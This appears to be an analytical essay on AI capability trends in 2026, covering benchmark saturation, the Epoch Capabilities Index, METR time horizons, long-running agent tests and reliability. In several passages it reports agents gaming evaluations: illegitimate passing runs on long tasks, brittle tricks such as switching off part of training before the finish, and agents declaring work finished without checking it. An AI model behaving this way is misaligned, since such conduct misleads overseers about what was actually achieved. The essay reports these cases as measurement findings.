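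FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

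The two scores come from different sets of problems, but no plausible correction to the set accounts for a rise from one in twenty problems solved to nearly all. FrontierMath went from almost entirely unsolved to useless for comparing the best models in 14 months, which shows that a benchmark can stop being informative with little warning.

Humanity's Last Exam has remained a useful test for longer. Its questions range from chemistry to law, and Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, helped write it as a harder successor. Lee reports that the best score rose by 31 points between early 2025 and April 2026. That score was still less than half of the maximum, so a real levelling off would have been visible, and none had appeared.

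Work on a computer screen, where agents used to lag furthest, is harder to judge from a single series of scores. On OSWorld, the best systems of early 2025 were still well below the human score of about 73%. By November 2026, on a different test, run by the company Browser Use to measure web browsing, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82% and its predecessor GPT-6.1 Sol 81%, according to thezvi. GPT-6.2 Sol also cost 35% less and ran faster. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, so OpenAI may have used the improvement to lower the price instead of raising the score, and the one-point gain may not mean that progress has levelled off.

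On other tests, scores improved a lot from one model to the next. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 failed 30% of the time on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, compared with 44% for its predecessor. On RoboDojo, where the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Anthropic published these scores to promote a new product, and companies rarely advertise tests on which a new model did no better.

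OpenAI's gains in November were smaller. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, at less than a third of the cost. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design, it scored 6.2 points higher and generated 22% less text. The two models came out eleven weeks apart, and gains of this size every eleven weeks would add up to more than 20 points a year.

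The best models from different companies also score about the same. thezvi notes that the leading models tied at 62 on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, unless Fable 5.2 ran at its most expensive setting. Companies can tie like this while all their scores are still rising, so the tie doesn't show that the field has hit a limit.

### Trends across many tests

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend, so it combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, or how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates these from the results of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one can share a scale even if no model gets an informative score on both.

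For example, GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025 with an ECI of 142, solved 78% of a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% of a set of FrontierMath problems. GPT-5 nano, another small model from that month, scored 3 points lower on the index and solved 8% of the FrontierMath set. If that slope held across the whole range, scores on the set would go from 8% to 92% over about 15 points. At the index's recent pace, that rise would take a little over a year.

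The index has no maximum. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A stronger model can score higher as long as some tests remain on which it can do better than its rivals.

The best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculated this rate from data up to 1 September 2026, and gives 6 points a year for models without that ability. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using a slightly different method, found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up around the same time, by 40% from October 2024.

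In late August 2026, there was a case that scores were levelling off. Claude Fable 5 had set the record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no major release in the next eleven weeks beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. By then the trend line had reached 165, which was 2.5 points above the record.

Then GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November, compared with Astra's 169. Epoch's trend had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was just inside the top of the range. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score eight days later. Pauses of about three months are normal in this series. In a similar lull a year earlier, the record rose by only 0.3 points between August and mid-November 2025.

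Some of the jump may come from a change Epoch made in early November to how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified error ranges and lets Epoch compare two models directly. Bogaart and colleagues say scores moved by only about 1 point on average, but an earlier Epoch analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November score. Even if the change added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model would have scored 171 on the old scale, still three above the trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the best score rose by 21 to 24 points, or 17 to 19 points a year.

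*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises a further doubt about how perfect scores are handled. On the kind of curve that links ability to test scores, no finite ability gives exactly 100%, so a perfect score has to be counted as slightly lower. The value chosen matters because the curve places a model scoring 99.9% about 50% further above the test's difficulty than a model scoring 99%. Perfect scores are most common among the newest models, and the positions of those models determine whether the trend is levelling off.

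The overall index can rise without every skill improving. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee splits the score by field. When GPT-6 Astra set the overall record, it scored 170 in mathematics. It set no record in software engineering, where it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

Anthropic's own figures point to faster progress. The company keeps a similar index for its models, and Infobae reports that METR found it rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Without the newest unreleased models, the figure was 1.7. thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos brought a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. That reading of the public data is reasonable, and it matters a lot for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research. Neither reading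 supports a slowdown, since the models are at or above the old trend in both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that agents can complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that recent progress on those tasks was faster than the earlier trend. This is a useful separate check because the institute sells no models. But hacking has the same weakness as coding, because developers can train models on tasks where software can immediately check whether a break-in succeeded.

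By November 2026, none of these combined measures showed the slowdown that the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted for 2026 or 2027.

### What levelling off would look like

A convincing case that scores are levelling off would need a test on which people still do clearly better than models, the remaining problems have correct answers, and new models from several companies fail to improve for a year or more. A better harness or a bigger budget should also fail to raise the score. None of the tests above meets that description. MMLU scores went flat for more than a year, but errors in the test limited how high they could go. ARC-AGI-1 scores have been flat since February 2026 because there is almost nothing left to solve. The standard version of ARC-AGI-3 has the most room below a known human score, but its history is only eight months long.

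But the list is not a fair sample. Researchers build tests that models are about to start passing, companies report the ones their products do well on, and a benchmark whose scores don't change for a year gets little attention. Skills at which models have stopped improving, if there are any, would therefore be the least likely to have a well-known chart. Some of the newer tests of less tidy work might turn out to measure such skills. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described a trial in which six models did some of Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But one round of results can't show a trend, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began near zero.

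The best candidate for a slowdown outside the benchmarks comes from Naam, who found that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own work grew slowly. He says it is falling further behind METR's trend. But growing more slowly than forecast for four months is far from levelling off, and the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If the 80% horizon barely grew over the following year while METR's horizons kept doubling, Naam would have strong evidence that the tests no longer tracked progress on the company's work.

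Even a complete stop in progress would take a long time to notice. If no model ever beat Fable 5.2's score of 174, the trend line wouldn't reach that score until about April 2027, because 174 was so far above the trend. The bottom of Epoch's 90% range wouldn't pass it until around August. Until then, scores that had stopped rising in November 2026 would still be within the range that steady progress predicts. A deliberate pause by the leading companies would look the same on the chart.

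## Whether agents stall on long runs where people keep improving

Each new model can outperform the last and still gain little from a second day on the same task, while people usually keep learning from what failed on the first. If agents can't learn this way, leaving one running for a month won't be enough to finish a month-long project.

RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, gave an early comparison of agents and human experts in November 2024. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer. Those agents are long out of date, but METR (2026) still thought in July 2026 that agents' gains flattened faster than people's on most tasks, though it added that this could change.

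Much newer agents showed the same pattern on a two-week programming contest from 2022. They stopped improving within 24 hours, while the top human entrants kept improving for the full two weeks. The top entrants are a demanding comparison, since an average programmer might also have run out of ideas after a day.

### Comparing agents and people by cost

Hours are an awkward unit for this comparison because an hour of an agent's work may cost a few dollars, or far more if the agent is running experiments on rented chips. In the same month, METR (2026) proposed using money instead. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than the person, and above it, less.

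METR explains the crossing with a model of apple picking. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement collects those quickly and then runs out. A second run doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found the improvements the agent can find.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

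To measure how much work people's progress took, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That figure hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so people were still getting nearly as much improvement per hour of work.

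Six models then worked alone from the 78th record, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it re-tested their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster than the one it started with. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%. Two-thirds of the agent's budget therefore went on work that a person would have done more cheaply.

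Some of the agents' gains were also of poor quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, such as a trick that switched off part of the training just before the finish. He called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs", although he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data.

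The estimated price of human work is the weakest part of this calculation. If 1% costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The $2,500 estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the published research that contributors borrowed from and the time they spent thinking. One of the two contributors who reported their hours had spent about 500 hours thinking and chatting about ideas for 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported spending directly on each record.

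METR also counted the agents' computing costs but not the people's. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas each contributor had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records. METR thinks a more economical harness would have achieved the same speed-ups for less money, but not much bigger ones. So the horizons may be several times too short, but the agents' curves flatten regardless of what human work costs.

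METR expects the measure to break down eventually. If agents' returns no longer flatten faster than people's, the two curves will not cross and there will be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Newer models and longer runs

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR's test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest limited to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. Lower scores are better. The starting program scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600. The table also shows how much of that gap each model closed in its best run.

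| Model | Score after 24 hours | Best score | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 (41% of the gap) | 2,726 (82%) | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 (36%) | 2,920 (54%) | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 (16%) | 3,018 (39%) | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 (19%) | 3,042 (36%) | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 (8%) | 3,234 (8%) | 1.1 days |

These agents kept improving after the first day. Fable 5 made half of its progress after that point, and Opus 4.8 made more than half. But they slowed down, with Fable 5 needing more than a week to match its first-day gain. It is unclear whether people slow down less on this contest, because Prime Intellect reports the human record but not the hours or money spent on it. The runs also differ in length, so GPT-5.5 might have looked better if it had run for a week.

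No model had matched the human record, but one was still improving on its ninth day of work on the same problem. That is evidence against the view that agents stop improving within a night. A year earlier, nobody would have let an agent work on one problem for nine days.

### What extra hours buy

The speedrun is a single problem. The broadest evidence on long runs comes from *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026), which gave agents 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each agent worked for at least 12 hours. It could submit its work repeatedly to a hidden judge, which returned a score or comments, and only its best result so far counted.

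The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 had earned three-quarters of its final score after two hours. Going from two hours to four added 6.7 points, and going from four to eight added 4.1. Nearly half the points were still available at the end, so the slowdown wasn't due to a lack of points left to win.

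Zhu and colleagues found that the average scores follow an S-shaped curve closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The scores in the table imply a ceiling of about 55 for Opus 4.8, with the agent reaching half of it in 50 minutes. On that curve, a second 12 hours would add one to two points. The researchers warn that the ceiling describes the range they measured and may not be an absolute limit, but the same curve shape also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

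The best score from repeated attempts will rise by luck alone, so a rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning. Zhu and colleagues tested for this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of six scored 36.1. The agent was therefore building on its earlier work, though it could get most of the score without doing so.

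Scores in individual runs rise much less smoothly than the average. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Its biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after the judge's scores had shown which part of the analysis was lowering its score most. Stopping the run at four hours because the score had levelled off would have missed that jump.

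Newer models also improve faster early in a run. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A two-hour test is too short to show whether newer models level off at a much higher score or reach a similar one sooner.

EdgeBench can't show whether agents stall where people keep improving, because nobody recorded people's scores on the same tasks. Zhu and colleagues give only estimates of how long an expert would need, which average 57 hours per task and go up to 320. These suggest that people would still be making progress long after the agents' curves had flattened. But the estimates don't include scores, so they don't show what an expert would have scored after 12 hours, or whether they would ever have scored above 51.

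### Running a simulated business

In other tests, the agent runs a business for months of simulated time. One decision affects the next, and a mistake may not show up until much later. These tests are closer to a manager's job than tests where the agent improves a program and gets a score within minutes.

In Vending-Bench, an early example, the agent manages one vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages, buying stock and negotiating with suppliers. Some agents lost track of what they were doing partway through. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat. Language models play the suppliers in both versions, which makes results vary from run to run. These suppliers may also give the agent a good deal in return for a promise that no real supplier would believe.

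*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) avoids this by using explicit rules for nearly everything in the simulated market. The agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It uses 34 software tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and sales records. The run ends if the cash balance drops below zero.

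Most models went bankrupt before day 500. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than they started with, and none did so consistently over three runs. All the models did worse than a simple fixed-rule program that uses no language model.

Losing to a simple program is a bad result, but it doesn't show how the agents compare with people. Whoever wrote the program's rules may have already known how the simulated market works, while the agents had to find out, so a human manager might also have lost to it.

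The individual runs show something very like a stall. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, built up a cash reserve and then became passive. It won more customers than Fable 5 early on, but by the middle of the simulation it had none. Fable 5 kept changing its strategy late into the run and held on to a smaller group of customers throughout.

Alibaba's Qwen team reports much better results in a different market. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds. The team ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finishing with ¥1.43 million on average, and four models went bankrupt in at least one run.

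The test compares the models only with one another and with their opening balance, so the fourteenfold increase in money doesn't show how they compare with an experienced shopkeeper, who might have made far more or far less. The test is more informative about learning. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of an item from the same honest supplier. Someone who remembered earlier negotiations could push the price down over the year, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of doing so. The model that learned most was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the same team that built the test.

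Profit can therefore grow all year without the agent getting better at the work. A shop with more capital can buy more stock and earn more even if its owner negotiates no better in December than in January.

### Time limits and harnesses

A low score on a long task may mean only that the agent ran out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, each with a 90-minute limit. The agents typed commands to complete tasks such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a broken program for analysing satellite images. They received credit for each part of a task they finished.

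Grok 4.5 did best, earning at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of the tasks and full credit on 19.6%. The average model reached 95% on only 6.4% of the tasks. Still, most of the 782 runs earned some credit, with 491 earning partial credit and another 50 passing at the 95% level.

The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, so many agents must still have been working when the test cut them off. Their scores measure how far they got in an hour and a half, not whether they had stalled. Time wasn't the only obstacle, though, since the three best models averaged 71 to 75 minutes, and Li and colleagues found that some agents stopped early without properly checking their work.

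The choice of tasks and models also matters. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro within 90 minutes, and they tested 17 models, none from Anthropic. Each task has a reference solution, which proves that the task can be done but not that a person could do it in 90 minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long each of 289 software and hacking tasks takes a person with the least text any agent processed to complete it. Agents had to process more text on tasks that take people longer. Setting the same text limit for every task therefore cuts off the longest ones first, which makes agents look worse at long tasks than they are.

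The harness also affects how long an agent keeps making progress. METR's speedrun harness had to prod agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished without trying very hard. E-Commerce Bench deletes the oldest part of the agent's record whenever it gets too long, and the agent can keep only 20 notes of its own. On ARC-AGI-3, as described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in a harness that managed the record differently.

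Results on very long runs suggest that the harness plays a smaller role than Chen, Wang and Qu give it in their survey, where they say it is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap on Prime Intellect's speedrun in one harness and 46% in another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared single agents with small organisations, in which one agent hires others, on 49 of the EdgeBench tasks. After 12 hours, the single agent scored 0.185 out of 1 and an organisation with four hired agents scored 0.198.

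Zhu and colleagues tested memory more directly by letting Opus 4.8 keep five times as much text in its context window. On 42 tasks, this raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. If a lack of memory had been slowing the agent down, the advantage should have grown during the run. Instead it shrank slightly, so the extra memory improved the agent's score at both points, but its progress still flattened.

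### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Long tasks may also be harder at every step, so comparing them with short tasks doesn't by itself show that length causes the failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty per step by lengthening a basic task. They measured length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if a confused agent takes 50 actions.

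They lengthened tasks in two ways. For database and operating system tasks, they added steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as another filter or permission check. For websites and simulated robots, they joined several separate tasks into one. METR wouldn't call these joined tasks long, since different workers could do the parts, but they still test whether the agent can keep track of several goals and make sure that work on one hasn't undone another.

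In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, agents did worse in all four settings as the number of steps rose. The number of steps they could handle varied a lot between settings. An agent controlling a simulated robot could reliably move one coloured cube but failed completely when the task needed three steps in a row, whereas agents on websites could handle that many.

Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven overlapping categories:

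- **Environment:** the agent misses a change in its surroundings, for instance by carrying on as though a failed command had worked.
- **Instructions:** it misreads the request, or the request is unclear and it doesn't ask.
- **False assumptions:** it treats a guess as a fact, such as assuming that every table in a database has a certain column.
- **Planning:** it does things in the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete.
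- **Accumulated errors:** it builds on its own earlier mistakes.
- **Memory limits:** information it needs is no longer available to it.
- **Forgetting:** it loses track of a condition that it was given at the start.

As tasks got longer, planning and memory became the main sources of failure. Wang and colleagues compared the language model's labels with human labels on 40 runs and found good agreement, better than that between the human labellers.

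They conclude that bigger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Their experiment doesn't really show this. It varied the length of the tasks to see how one generation of models fails, but a claim about bigger models needs a comparison between generations. In Prime Intellect's results, Opus 5 got further in three days than Opus 4.8 did in the same harness.

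*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' behaviour became unstable when the record of their past steps grew too long. Running several attempts in parallel avoids this problem, and at least one attempt was often right, but the agents frequently failed to identify it.

Agents on EdgeBench or the speedrun don't face this difficulty, because a program scores every attempt and the best one counts. Most real projects have no such program, so agents may stall earlier on them than on these tests unless a person reviews their work along the way.

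### Where the comparison with people exists

RE-Bench, the two-week contest and METR's speedrun test all show agents levelling off below people who had more time or money. All three involve programming or machine learning problems with a numerical score, which should suit agents. METR's result is the least certain about where people overtake agents, because it depends on an estimated price. None of the three shows how Fable 5 or anything newer compares with a person given the same budget. In Prime Intellect's runs, Fable 5 was still short of the human record after nearly nine days, but it was still gaining on it.

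In the other tests, agents slow down, go bankrupt or run out of time, but the results don't show that people would have done better. To make that comparison on EdgeBench, having an expert attempt each of the 134 tasks once would take about 7,700 hours by the researchers' estimates and cost about $1.15 million at the wage METR assumed. Even then, single attempts would give little information about how much experts differ.

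## Whether reliability keeps pace with task length

EdgeBench and the speedrun count only the best attempt, so a failed attempt wastes nothing but time and money. But someone who asks an agent to prepare a tax return needs that return to be right, and may not be able to tell which of ten versions is correct.

### The 50% standard

A 50% success rate is convenient to measure because that is where it changes fastest with task length, and because a run is more informative when success and failure are both likely.

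A 50% success rate is a poor standard for handing over work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. An agent tries it first, then the person spends an hour checking the result and redoes the whole job if the agent failed. This takes six hours of the person's time on average, a saving of 40%. If checking takes five hours, it saves nothing. In general, the agent saves time only if checking time, as a fraction of the time the person needs to do the job, is lower than the agent's success rate. This assumes the person catches every mistake.

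Many employers would want a success rate nearer 99%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that it is hard to design such tasks and to measure how long people take on them. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on faulty tasks.

METR's TH1.1 suite has too few tasks to show that an agent is 99% reliable at a given task length. An agent would have to pass 299 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeating the same tasks would help little, because an agent mostly either can do a task or can't.

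### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, 20 steps succeed only 36% of the time. The number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s is:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the number of steps.

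| Chance of error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 138 | 44 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The table supports both sides of the dispute. An agent whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% barely improves on a test of single steps, yet it can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate. But an agent that completes 69-step tasks half the time would have to cut its error rate per step by a factor of 69 to complete them 99% of the time.

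Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether p stays constant over a long run. They removed planning and outside knowledge from the task. The model received a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, it looked up the given words and added their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn.

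Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, so the models did worse than pⁿ predicts. To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more old mistakes a model saw, the more new ones it made, and using a bigger model didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. A change in how models work can therefore remove one cause of rising per-step error. The task was adding numbers, which gives an agent no chance to notice a bad plan and change it, so the results provide little evidence about recovery.

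### Ord's constant-risk model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same arithmetic to METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He replaced steps with human time and supposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which works like a half-life, so each additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Under this model, h alone determines the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times h, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of h.

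Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives the model an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The right-hand column extends METR's logistic curve through those two points.

| | Constant risk | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 30% |

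METR's curve predicts that the agent will fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on very long ones than Ord's constant-risk model does. The uncertainty for this one agent is too wide to show which fits better. If its 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours, which is within METR's interval of 27 to 170 minutes. But the six recent AI models in Metavert's list all have shorter 80% horizons than Ord's formula predicts.

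The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. A risk of failure per minute that is the same for every task can't explain why GPT-5 always solved some of the tasks near its horizon and never solved others.

Ord's idea could be right for each task and still be wrong for a mixed collection of tasks. Suppose a hypothetical agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout each task, with a half-life of 500 hours on half of the tasks and two hours on the other half. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is an hour and a half, far below the 3.9 hours that a single 12-hour half-life would give. Its 99% horizon is three and a half minutes.

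Neither 10 minutes nor 19 seconds is a reliable estimate of a 99% horizon, because both lie far outside the data. The same calculation on METR's curve gives about three and a half minutes for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is eleven times as long as for Opus 4.6, although the 50% horizon is less than one and a half times as long. Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes makes the 99% horizon even harder to estimate, since a tiny improvement could move it from one end of that range to the other. If faulty scoring rejected correct work on 2% of tasks at every length, no agent would have a 99% horizon.

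### The 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is much closer to the data. Metavert took these figures from METR's file for the TH1.1 suite in October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.4 |
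| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 5.6 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon isn't shrinking. On METR's older suite it was 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, and it was about the same for Mythos, a year after o3. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 3.6 times and the 80% horizon 3.8 times. By this measure, reliability has kept pace with task length, but the 80% horizon is still several times shorter than the 50% horizon.

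The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is very noisy for any single model. When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and concluded that the model stood out mainly on longer tasks. Re-estimating the model on the new task suite, TH1.1, nearly doubled that figure but hardly changed the 50% horizon, so the ratio fell from almost 11 to 6 even though the model was the same. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1, so a long series of comparable ratios isn't possible.

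The model with the longest 50% horizon doesn't always have the longest 80% horizon. In May 2026 METR put the horizons of the best public models of that winter at about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. Judging by the intervals, the first number belongs to Opus 4.6 and the second to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company choosing between the two for work that it can't easily check might have preferred Gemini, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

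Cheating may also increase the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Any illegitimate runs they missed would make agents look better on the longest tasks, which would raise the 50% horizon more than the 80% one.

Marcus pointed out in May that METR's suite could still measure agents well at 80% success instead of 50%. The strongest models' intervals support this, since they are narrower at 80%. The top of Mythos's interval is 6.5 times the bottom at 50%, but 4.2 times at 80%, because the suite has many more tasks of around three hours than of around seventeen. But his complaint about the 50% threshold is somewhat weaker if the 80% horizon keeps growing at the same rate, because the tasks an agent can do fairly reliably are then getting longer too.

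METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, requiring greater reliability would delay when agents reach a given task length, but horizons would keep growing. At METR's doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, a sixfold difference in horizon equals a delay of 11 months. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% would mean a delay of 26 months on Ord's model, and 47 months on METR's curve for Opus 4.6.

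The expectation is hard to test because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. The last few percent of failures may also have causes that greater skill doesn't remove, such as an ambiguous instruction or a tool that crashes. On real research tasks inside AI companies, even the 80% horizons are far shorter, about 16 minutes for OpenAI by Naam's estimate and nine for Google.

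### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

Some forecasts have been too high and others too low. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3 and Claude Opus 4. A commenter read the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* as requiring four hours by the end of 2025 and did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year. None did, and GPT-5.2, released in December, had an 80% horizon of about an hour. Mythos came within an hour of the four-hour mark in April 2026, and its uncertainty interval includes four hours, so the curve was early by about four months or somewhat more.

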